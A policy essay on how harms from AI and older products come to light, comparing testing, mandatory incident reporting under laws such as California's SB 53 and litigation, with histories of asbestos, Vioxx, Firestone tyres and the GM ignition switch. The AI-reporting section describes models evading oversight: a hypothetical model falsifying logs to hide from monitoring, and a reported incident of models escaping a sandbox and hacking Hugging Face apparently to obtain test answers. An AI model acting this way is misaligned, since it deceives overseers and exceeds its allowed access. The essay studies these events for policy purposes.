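How easily an AI release can be reversed depends on the product. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Gans's model also assumes that damage stops when use stops. That fits misleading advice fairly well, but deaths are permanent, so the figure for first-year damage has to be large enough to account for any that occur that year.

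A bigger weakness is the assumption that use reveals harm promptly. Americans had used many of the chemicals in the 1984 survey for years without anyone finding out whether they were toxic. A product that slightly raises the rate of a common injury can also go unnoticed.

Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for products that perform much the same in the laboratory as outside it, as many physical products do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but alter how people behave once everyone uses it. A short trial can also overstate harm. Generative AI might look bad in a brief school trial because it makes assessment harder, even if students later find better ways to learn with it.

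The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, because the beta test of Guerreiro and colleagues is itself a small release to real users. Both sides could therefore accept a staged release, but they would argue about how many people the first stage should include. In Guerreiro and colleagues' earlier version, even a tiny group revealed as much as a full launch, so caution had almost no downside. In the 2025 version, a small group may reveal nothing.

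### How the rules affect who looks

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) centres on the decision to investigate, which nobody has to make in Gans's model. A firm has limited resources, and any it uses to look for harm can't go towards developing the product. The regulator can investigate only after launch. It can fine the firm if someone has proved harm and, depending on the rules, may also be able to ban a product whose harm remains unknown.

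Rules that lead the regulator to make the right decisions leave the firm with no reason to look for harm. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator lets an unexamined product stay on sale, so the firm's research could only expose it to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans unexamined products, and the firm might do research to escape the ban. But the regulator will investigate as much as it should only if it can impose the maximum fine, which takes all the firm's profit. The firm then gains nothing by escaping the ban. Wagner's complaint about damages therefore applies to fines as well.

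Under a rule that works like pre-release approval, a firm will investigate if it earns nothing without evidence and keeps some profit once it has evidence. In some cases it will investigate more than society would want, at the expense of developing the product.

Figueroa and colleagues also calculate the best available compromise for a product worth 2 units, half in profit and half in benefit to consumers. When the expected harm is about 1.5 units or less, the best rules leave all the research to the regulator. From 1.65 units upward, the best rules allow bans without proof and keep fines moderate, and the firm spends 38 to 46 percent of its resources looking for harm. At 1.65 units, the product's value still exceeds its expected harm, so the regulator is threatening to ban a useful product to make the firm study it.

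Competition can further weaken the incentive to do safety research. In one numerical example with two rivals, neither did any when the outcome of their race depended little on luck. When luck mattered more, each still did less than a monopolist would, but together they were sometimes more likely than the monopolist to discover the harm.

The model assumes that anything the firm learns becomes public, but DuPont's silence about C8 gives reason to doubt that. An approval rule can make a firm run a study, but officials still need a way to check that they have received all the results.

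### Which harms could a test have shown?

Whether Gans or the advocates of testing are right depends largely on the share of serious AI harms that a pre-release test could have revealed. Researchers could try to estimate this share by taking a list of known harms and asking, for each one, whether an affordable test that someone had reason to run would have exposed it. The thresholds of one-third and two-thirds come from invented numbers, but with other numbers it would still be true that the more harms such tests would have caught, the stronger the case for making companies wait.

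Judging what a test could have shown is hard. After the thalidomide disaster, researchers produced similar defects in rabbits but had much less success with rats. A company that had tested pregnant rats in 1957 might have declared the drug safe. Whether thalidomide's harm counts as detectable therefore depends on which animal we assume the company would have tested.

Rare harms are hard to detect before release because the tests must be very large. Wagner cites a calculation that it would take three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a cancer risk is below one in a million. AI developers can run a million test conversations far more easily than a laboratory can raise a million rats, but they also need tests of that size. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has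 about a 1 percent chance of showing it, while a service handling 100 million conversations a day would produce about a hundred such answers in that day.

Running more test conversations helps only if they resemble real ones. Testers can easily check for a dangerous answer to a question they have thought to ask, but it is harder for them to reproduce the effect of six months of daily conversation on a lonely teenager, or to anticipate how criminals will adapt a model once they have it. Drug regulators also keep finding harms after approval, despite human trials. But for catastrophic capabilities, learning from use may be unacceptable, however little tests can show.

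A useful estimate would also separate harms that withdrawing the product could have stopped from those it could not. A test that catches half of all harmful products would justify delaying a model whose weights anyone can download but, in the example above, not a chatbot that its maker can switch off.

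## The case for mandatory incident reporting

Gans's argument for early release depends on someone noticing harm in time to withdraw the product. Users and engineers often notice when something goes wrong, but what they know may never leave the company. Mandatory incident reporting is meant to get this information to an authority within days.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for applying this idea to AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. The report proposes requiring developers to report specified events and letting users report them too.

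### What reports could add

The most obvious advantage of mandatory reporting is speed. California now gives developers 15 days to report a serious event, whereas Tennant had been suing DuPont for about two years when the EPA received the data on C8 and the placenta. However, a deadline only helps if the company obeys it, and DuPont had ignored a reporting deadline.

Reports can also cover events that would never lead to a lawsuit, such as a near miss in which an engineer stops a model from switching off the software that monitors it. They can cover small losses spread across thousands of users, which rarely justify a lawyer's time.

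A testing rule works only for dangers that someone thought to test for. Bommasani and colleagues would instead define reportable events by their results, such as harm to life, property or finances, so regulators could learn about a danger without having predicted its cause.

An authority that receives reports from several companies can also see patterns that no single company could. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, often works on models from different developers. One company may dismiss a strange failure as a fluke, but an authority that hears of the same failure from four companies has reason to investigate. Companies have tried to share some of this information themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, describes an agreement under which firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information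 about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access and dangerous capabilities. The institute found little detail on how the firms use the agreement.

Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to be fairly cheap, because a company does the paperwork only after an incident. But the authority still has to read and investigate the reports. They cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits are probably much larger.

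Some of the advice from Bommasani and colleagues weakens their own argument. They recommend starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, since a broad one could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and widening it as officials learn. But mandatory reports won't cover harms outside the first definition, so they won't show officials that those harms should be added. Voluntary reports from users could fill part of this gap, if users can see the harm. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they test thoroughly before release and publish a summary. That seems unwise if some harms appear only in use, because officials would hear less about those harms.

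### How aviation reporting works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could descend after a controller cleared them to approach the airport. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

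The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter for details, and they remove identifying information before adding a report to a public database.

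The FAA also does not use the reports to punish the people who send them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for someone who broke the rule unintentionally and sent NASA a report within ten days.

NASA sends alerts about hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, and researchers look for patterns in the accumulated reports. A 1986 NASA study used the reports to describe the "hearback problem", in which a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly and the controller doesn't notice. Most of these mistakes do no damage, so accident investigations alone would reveal few of them.

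NASA's system is voluntary, so it is an imperfect model for a mandatory one. Airlines and other aircraft operators must separately report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that the board's specialist teams produce a detailed public record of what went wrong. Aviation combines a legal duty to report the worst events with protection for people who volunteer information about less serious ones, much as Bommasani and colleagues propose for AI.

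The AI laws passed so far rely on reports from companies, which may fear a fine or a lawsuit. None of them gives engineers an independent body to confide in, as pilots have in NASA. California's law comes closest. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels inside companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

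### The AI reporting laws in December 2026

California's main reporting law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect in January 2026 and covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

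The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties but not those for general-purpose models. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can hold human-like conversations and meet a user's social needs.

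| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour reports; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | A state office; no duty to publish reports |
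| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of systemic-risk models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Mainly providers | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive events | National authorities |
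| SB 243 (California, reports from July 2027) | Companion chatbot operators | No single event; operators count referrals to crisis services | Yearly | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data |

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) call the existing duties narrow and fragmented. Reports under the two EU duties go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them.

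The definitions matter more than the deadlines, and three invented events show how much they leave out.

Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. SB 53 covers a death caused by "loss of control" of a model, but a developer would probably argue that harmful replies are not a loss of control. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as a risk that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One suicide is far below that threshold. The EU definition is broader because it includes incidents that lead to a death "directly or indirectly". A company whose model is classed as a systemic risk would have to report the suicide if it accepted that the model had contributed.

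SB 243 concerns this kind of harm more directly than the others, but it does not require a report on the death. The operator's yearly total counts referrals to crisis lines, so it would include this case only if the chatbot had referred the teenager to one. The total would omit cases where the chatbot never made a referral, which would usually be the worse failure.

California's SB 53 requires a report on stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. New York's rule is probably the same, because its definition largely follows California's. In the EU, a company that has signed the code of practice has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, even if nobody has been hurt. An early warning of theft would be especially useful, because officials could prepare for misuse of the model before it happens.

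In the third event, a model detects that a monitoring program is checking its work and falsifies its logs to hide from its developer that it has copied data it should not have. SB 53 covers this even without an injury, provided the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The National Law Review describes the trigger as a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert safety controls. New York would probably require a report too. The EU's definition depends on harm, so the deception alone would not qualify.

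The EU could therefore learn of the suicide and the theft but not the deception, while California would learn only of the deception. None of the three clearly falls under the EU's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems.

### The company decides what counts

On SB 53's reporting form, a developer gives the date, a short description, whether the model was being used internally, and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the developer has 15 days to report after discovering such an incident. If the developer's lawyers conclude that the event does not qualify, the developer files nothing, and the state may never learn that they considered the question.

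The main weakness of mandatory reporting is that it relies on companies to report their own incidents. People can honestly disagree about what terms such as "loss of control" cover, and a company that faces bad publicity has a reason to prefer the narrower reading. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but first has to find out about the unreported event. DuPont did not report its data on C8 even though it faced much larger potential penalties.

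California has some other sources of information. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Members of the public can report incidents through the same Cal OES portal as developers. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. An outsider can report a chatbot's strange behaviour, but only an employee is likely to know that a model falsified its logs.

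A breach in July 2026 exposed a different problem. The company disclosed this serious event, but the law didn't cover it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with the usual safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch outside software, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test answers.

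Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and announced it on July 16. Days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own models and said so publicly. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because nobody had died or been injured and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state also said the hack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

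A report to the state would have done little to get the news out sooner, since both companies published what they knew. KQED raises the more troubling question of how often models have escaped at companies that said nothing. When KQED published its article, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also included incidents involving Google and Meta. It is hard to tell from this whether escapes became more common or companies became more willing to admit them.

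California officials then turned to other powers. The attorney general opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A subpoena can compel much more detail than SB 53's short form, but officials can issue one only if they know that something happened, and in this case they knew because the companies had announced it.

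The breach also created pressure to change the law. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

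*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and says California needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. A sensible change would be to require reports of any unauthorised access to outside systems by a model, even if nobody was injured and even if it began in a test. The company would still have to recognise and report the event, but it would have less room to argue about whether the event qualified.

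### Databases built from news stories

Volunteers and international bodies have tried to collect reports of AI incidents without waiting for laws. The best-known effort, the AI Incident Database, was inspired by aviation and gathers news reports and other public accounts of AI harms and near harms. It contained 962 incidents when Richards and colleagues downloaded it in March 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor that uses machine learning to scan the news.

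These databases have no investigators like those in aviation. Journalists seldom learn enough about a system to explain why it failed, and the companies rarely provide the missing information. Richards and colleagues report that, after the database's editors began recording public responses, only 5.8 percent of new incidents had one from a company or other responsible party. They think the database is more useful for studying who takes responsibility after a failure than for helping engineers prevent the next one.

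News coverage is also a poor guide to how often things go wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing driverless cars. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match.

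They also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare occurrence". The two sets of phases matched 15 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. Some of the mismatch arises because the database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, while the state's reports include collisions too minor for newspapers to mention. Even so, someone relying on the news would have had little idea when collisions in California were rising or falling. News reports about driverless cars also appeared an average of 170 days after the event.

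Even a complete count can mislead, because it combines three quantities:

*recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded*

Suppose that in one year use of a chatbot triples, harm per conversation falls by 40 percent, and press interest doubles the share of harms that get into a database. The number of recorded harms rises to 3 × 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 times its old level, while total harm rises by only 80 percent. An official planning crisis services would rightly look at total harm, and an engineer judging a new safeguard would rightly look at harm per conversation.

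Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate separately how often people turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and how often the chatbots respond badly. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking such support in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from roughly 60 percent to a third.

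These figures are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's published estimates of how often its users show suicidal intent and how well its models respond, then assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. Products popular with teenagers could be much worse. After allowing for uncertainty, they put only a 59 percent probability on their conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. The AI Incident Database could not have shown whether they were right. It had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but a couple of the 2025 entries were broad reports that each represented thousands of cases.

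Mandatory reports should eventually provide better data than news stories, but so far outsiders have almost nothing to analyse. California has published no count of the reports received under SB 53. Its first yearly summary is due in 2027, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The summary will be hard to interpret because the reporting form has no field for how many people were using the model or how much work it was doing when the incident happened. SB 243's yearly totals will have a similar problem. A rise in crisis referrals could mean that more users are in distress, that the chatbot has become better at recognising distress, or that it has more users.

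## Which channel is faster: the record in drugs, cars and asbestos

The AI reporting laws are too new to show whether they reveal harms quickly, but older products have a long record. Four of the best-documented cases are asbestos, the painkiller Vioxx, Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers, and the ignition switch in small General Motors (GM) cars. No channel was fastest in all four. In several, someone identified the danger years before anyone with the power to stop it acted.

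### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that companies used in insulation, brake linings and fireproofing. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described its dust as a danger to workers. In 1924 a doctor published the case of Nellie Kershaw, a textile worker who had died of scarred lungs. The British government then ordered a survey, which in 1930 found lung scarring in about a quarter of the 363 workers examined. Britain issued dust-control rules for asbestos factories in 1931.

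By 1933 American workers had brought eleven suits over lung disease against the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville, which settled them for about $30,000 on condition that the workers' lawyer bring no more. Most workers who fell ill later could not sue their employers, because workers' compensation laws had replaced such suits with fixed payments. Few lawyers therefore had a reason to demand the industry's files.

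Medical researchers proved that asbestos caused cancer. In 1955 a British study linked it to lung cancer, and in 1960 doctors in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues reported 45 deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining among 632 insulation workers in the New York area, when six or seven would have been expected.

The modern American lawsuits came after this research. Clarence Borel, a Texan who had installed insulation since 1936, learned in 1969 that he had asbestosis, the scarring disease, and sued the manufacturers that year. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his favour. By then the US government had limited the amount of asbestos in workplace air. In 1977 lawyers obtained letters from the 1930s in which industry executives discussed minimising publicity about asbestosis.

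Inspectors and doctors suspected that asbestos was harmful, medical studies proved it, and officials imposed the first controls. The lawsuits came decades too late to uncover the harm, but they probably did more than regulators to end the use of asbestos in the United States. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it, while a court struck down most of the EPA's 1989 ban in 1991.

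### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999. Ross and colleagues noted that concerns about the heart had come up during the drug's development, the medical news site MDedge reported. In March 2000 Merck got the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks.

Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. A trial comparing two active drugs cannot rule this out, because the same gap would appear whether one drug caused heart attacks or the other prevented them. A trial against a placebo could show which was true, and one was under way, though it was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. By September 2004 it showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx as among those on the placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug that month.

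Trials therefore raised the suspicion, proved the harm and prompted the withdrawal. Patients had been suing since 2001, but their suits contributed only later evidence, by giving researchers access to Merck's data. Ross and colleagues used these data to pool 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 participants, according to the news service HealthDay. They concluded that the risk was apparent nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. Merck called the methods flawed, and the researchers had worked as consultants for people suing the company. The estimate is still plausible, because the VIGOR trial had already suggested the same risk.

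The case only partly supports pre-release rules. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, and the results of both key trials came out after that. But the trials were the kind of controlled study that drug companies have to run to get approval, so Merck had the staff and methods to do them. The FDA added a warning about heart risks to the label in 2002 but left the drug on sale.

### Firestone tyres

Firestone began making the ATX tyre in 1991 and later made the similar Wilderness AT. The tread on some of these tyres peeled off at speed. This was especially dangerous on the Ford Explorer, which came with these tyres and, like other sport utility vehicles, rolled over more easily than an ordinary car.

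The Center for Auto Safety's *Ford Explorer-Firestone Tire* reports that families were suing by the early 1990s and that several of their lawyers had recognised a pattern by 1996. The research firm Strategic Safety also started looking into the tyres that year, and says it had identified about 30 cases by 1998 (Strategic Safety, 2001).

Samuel Boyden, a claims analyst at the insurer State Farm, noticed the pattern too. On 22 July 1998 he contacted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates car defects and can order recalls. He followed up with an email about 21 failures of Firestone ATX tyres, 14 of them on Explorers, and raised the subject twice more in 1999.

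NHTSA did nothing. Its head, Sue Bailey, told a U.S. House hearing that an employee had analysed the email and written a memo. She then had to correct herself, because the memo dated from August 2000 and the employee did not remember the email.

Bailey later defended the decision in testimony that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Firestone Tire Recall* (2003). Firestone had made about 47 million of the tyres by the end of 1999, and NHTSA had received 46 reports about them in nine years. All kinds of tyres fail sometimes, so 46 looked like very few. But comparing the reports with total production hid the most useful fact in Boyden's email, that two-thirds of his cases involved one vehicle model.

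On 7 February 2000 KHOU, a Houston television station, broadcast a report on Firestone tyres. NHTSA had 90 complaints about the tyres when it opened an investigation on 2 May, more than 300 when Firestone recalled 14.4 million of them on 9 August, and 1,400 by the end of that month. The deaths reported in those complaints rose from four in May to 88 at the end of August. Most of the increase came from people reporting older crashes, so the complaint count mainly reflected how many people knew there was something to report.

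The best evidence of a defect came from Firestone's own claims records. Jacques Nasser, Ford's chief executive, told the House hearing that individual lawsuits had looked like scattered dots. Ford saw the trend only when it sorted Firestone's claims by tyre type, date and factory. Tyres from a plant in Decatur, Illinois, stood out, as *Firestone Tire Recall* (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001) also describes.

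Lawyers and an insurer were the first outsiders to suspect the tyres, and a manufacturer's claims data showed that they were right. Television coverage and the investigation that followed forced the recall. Senator Ernest Hollings credited trial lawyers with exposing the danger, which is fair with regard to its discovery but doesn't explain why the recall took four more years.

### The TREAD Act

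Congress responded in October 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. Until then, NHTSA could ask a company for its claims records during an investigation, but it relied mostly on drivers' complaints to decide whether to open one. Firestone had far more information than NHTSA did. When the agency opened its case, the company had recorded 2,288 claims for property damage and 193 for injuries, and faced 66 lawsuits, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002).

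The gap extended beyond Firestone. In a random sample of 59 NHTSA cases from 1998, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that NHTSA had 483 complaints about the problems in question, while the manufacturers had 5,235.

The TREAD Act requires manufacturers to send NHTSA regular early-warning reports on deaths, injuries, property damage claims and other signs of trouble, whether or not an investigation is open. The law also covers problems abroad, because Ford had replaced Firestone tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999 without having to tell American officials.

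The inspector general doubted that more data would be enough. NHTSA's screeners had about 12 minutes for each complaint. In the sample, they recommended 38 investigations, and investigators did not follow ten of those recommendations. Between 1989 and 1998 the agency received 153 complaints about fires, smoke or melting in the steering columns of two models, and never opened an investigation. The Act also left out insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers, who had recognised the Firestone pattern before anyone else outside the companies.

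### The General Motors ignition switch

GM's ignition switch became a test of the new system. The switch, fitted to the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars, could slip out of the "run" position if a driver's knee or a heavy key ring knocked it. The engine then cut out, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

NHTSA had the necessary information early. It received data on the defect starting in 2003, and some entries described the switch specifically (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2015). In 2006, a Cobalt crashed in Wisconsin, killing two young women. A state trooper named Young investigated and found five earlier complaints to federal regulators about stalling Cobalts, along with a GM bulletin warning dealers about the switch. He concluded that the switch had slipped and disabled the airbags. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that an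 Indiana University team studied the same crash in 2007 and reached the same conclusion.

Both GM and NHTSA overlooked the trooper's finding. GM had an electronic copy of his report in 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switch recalled seeing it until 2014. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that NHTSA's investigators misunderstood how newer airbags worked and missed repeated clues. According to Automotive Fleet, the agency's staff considered an investigation in 2007 and decided against it.

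The early-warning reports did not correct the mistake. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an advocacy group in a dispute with GM, argued that GM's reports had revealed deaths linked to the switch as early as 2004. But by NHTSA's own account, described in a separate Automotive Fleet article, its early-warning staff asked GM about several crashes, received inadequate answers and did not pursue the matter. The inspector general found in 2015 that the agency was not following standard statistical practices when it analysed the reports. The agency's senior investigators considered the data too inconsistent to be very useful.

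GM also had warnings from its own lawyers and engineers. In 2007 an engineer working with GM's defense lawyers on injury claims began tracking airbag failures in Cobalts and noticed a pattern. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that GM's lawyers failed to heed warnings that the company could face punitive damages.

The family of Brooke Melton, who died in her Cobalt in 2010, finally exposed the cause. An engineer hired by their lawyer, Lance Cooper, compared the switch from her car with a new one and found that the parts inside differed, although both carried the same part number. By April 2013 Cooper was questioning the GM engineer responsible for the switch about this under oath. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety notes in *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that GM had changed the part in 2006 without giving it a new number. This helped hide the defect, because anyone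 who relied on GM's parts records would have assumed that older and newer cars had the same switch.

Nine months later, on 31 January 2014, GM decided on a recall that eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. It recalled millions more for ignition problems that year. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved 111 death claims.

Drivers and officials therefore knew of the stalling first, and by 2007 a trooper had explained the deaths, but it was a lawsuit that later produced the proof GM could not ignore. If NHTSA had acted on the information it already had, it might have saved up to seven years. A House committee also thought the agency could have identified the defect by 2007, according to the Cars.com article *New House Report Blasts NHTSA*.

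### The lags compared

The table follows the stages of detection lag, but adds the first lawsuits and ends with the first major action by the maker or the government. Some dates are approximate, especially for asbestos, where the events took place in several countries.

| | Asbestos | Vioxx | Firestone tyres | GM switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product in use | Before 1898 | 1999 | 1991 | About 2003 |
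| Documented suspicion | 1898 | March 2000 | 1996 | 2003 for stalling; 2007 for airbags |
| Authority has the information | 1898 (Britain) | 2000 | July 1998 | 2003 to 2007 |
| First lawsuits or claims | Late 1920s (US) | 2001 | Early 1990s | By 2007 |
| Outsiders obtain internal evidence | 1977 | Mostly after 2004 | Summer 2000 | April 2013 |
| Wide publicity | 1960s | 2000 to 2004 | February 2000 | February 2014 |
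| Major action | 1931 (Britain); about 1972 (US) | September 2004 | August 2000 | January 2014 |
| **Suspicion to action** | 33 years (Britain); 74 (US) | 4.5 years | About 4 years | 7 to 11 years |
| **Authority informed to action** | 33 years (Britain) | About 4 years | 2 years | 7 to 11 years |
| **First lawsuits to action** | More than 40 years (US) | About 3 years | About 7 years | At least 7 years |

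The Vioxx suits did not cause the withdrawal, so the last row does not measure how fast lawsuits work, but it does show that a first suit is a poor guide to when anything will change. The Firestone lawsuits began about five years before State Farm's email, but the time from the email to the recall was much shorter.

The two car cases differ most in what happened once an authority had the information. NHTSA opened a Firestone investigation 85 days after the KHOU broadcast, and the recall followed 99 days later. It had ignored State Farm's email for 21 months. The agency could evidently act quickly once it paid attention, and the law did not change between the email and the broadcast.

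### Why the order differs

One reason is how long the injury takes to appear. Mesothelioma usually develops 20 to 50 years after exposure. A worker cannot sue over it until then, and by that time the employer may have closed and witnesses may have died. Limitation periods, the deadlines for filing a suit, made this worse. In some states the period used to start when the worker was exposed, so the right to sue could expire before the worker fell ill. Many courts and legislatures later started it when the victim discovered the disease, or should have. Tyres fail much sooner, but NHTSA found in its 2001 engineering analysis that treads generally separated only after several years of use.

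The kind of evidence needed matters at least as much. Melton's switch was a physical object that an engineer could take apart, so a single death was enough to reveal a defect in millions of cars. Heart attacks are common, so only a comparison of groups could reveal the extra cases among Vioxx patients, and Merck was running the trials that compared them. Asbestos fell between these two cases because mesothelioma rarely has another cause, but lung cancer often does, so Selikoff had to count deaths among hundreds of workers.

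Cost keeps most small claims out of court. Firestone had about 35 property damage claims for every lawsuit. A driver whose tread came off and dented a wing had no reason to hire a tyre expert, and no lawyer would have taken the case for a share of the repair bill. Because these minor failures were so numerous, they were the best early evidence of the defect. Regulators who wait for lawsuits will find such a defect only after it has killed people. Reports can reveal it much earlier, which is the strongest argument for the TREAD Act's approach.

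Reports lose this advantage if nobody reads them properly. NHTSA had few people to screen tens of thousands of complaints a year, and its staff could dismiss a pattern that contradicted their beliefs about cars. Cooper, as a plaintiff's lawyer, had one crash to explain and a financial reason to keep going until he could, but he started only after Melton had died.

Lawyers may also keep what they find to themselves. Several lawyers suing Firestone told NHTSA nothing for years. They had reason to worry that the agency would open an investigation, find too little and close it, which would have given Firestone an argument in court. Some settlements also required families to stay silent, as CBS News' *Hush Money?* reported. Hollings, a former trial lawyer, defended the profession by saying that a lawyer cannot ask a client to turn down a good settlement for the sake of publicity. He described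 a lawyer's duty fairly, but that duty is also why people can't rely on lawyers to warn them of dangers.

Strategic Safety disputed the claim that this silence held NHTSA back. It said that the suits were public, that Ford was a defendant in most of them, and that by June 1999 the agency's database already contained 36 complaints about tyre failures on Explorers and Ranger pickups. It also said it had taken the pattern to national news media in 1998. This suggests that NHTSA could have found the problem without the lawyers' help. But the agency could easily have missed 36 complaints collected over several years. A phone call from a lawyer who had already assembled the cases would have made that less likely, though State Farm's experience shows that even a call might have failed.

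Lawyers sometimes tell regulators what they find. After GM had announced its first recall, a plaintiff's lawyer asked NHTSA to examine how long the company had waited and told the agency that the recall had left out some of the affected cars, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Response to NHTSA's “Path Forward”*. The DuPont litigation over C8 is a better example of an early warning, because Robert Bilott sent the EPA what he had found while the danger was still largely unknown.

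### What four famous cases can prove

These histories show that no single channel always comes first. The harm from asbestos and Vioxx was not discovered through lawsuits, and incident reports did not lead to a timely GM recall even though the agency had them. The cases also show how particular failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, since all four became famous partly because something went badly wrong.

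Studying only scandals understates how often regulators catch defects. Suppose that 100 car models have serious defects, and that a regulator working from complaints gets 95 of them recalled within a year. The other five kill people for a decade until lawyers expose them. Newspapers and Congress will concentrate on those five, so a study of scandals will include only the regulator's failures. NHTSA was opening about 67 investigations a year around 2000, and hardly anyone remembers most of them.

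The record also leaves out harms that nobody has discovered. If there are many, every channel is slower than its known successes suggest. The problem is probably worst for lawsuits, because they depend on a victim who can identify the cause, but nobody has counted the missed harms.

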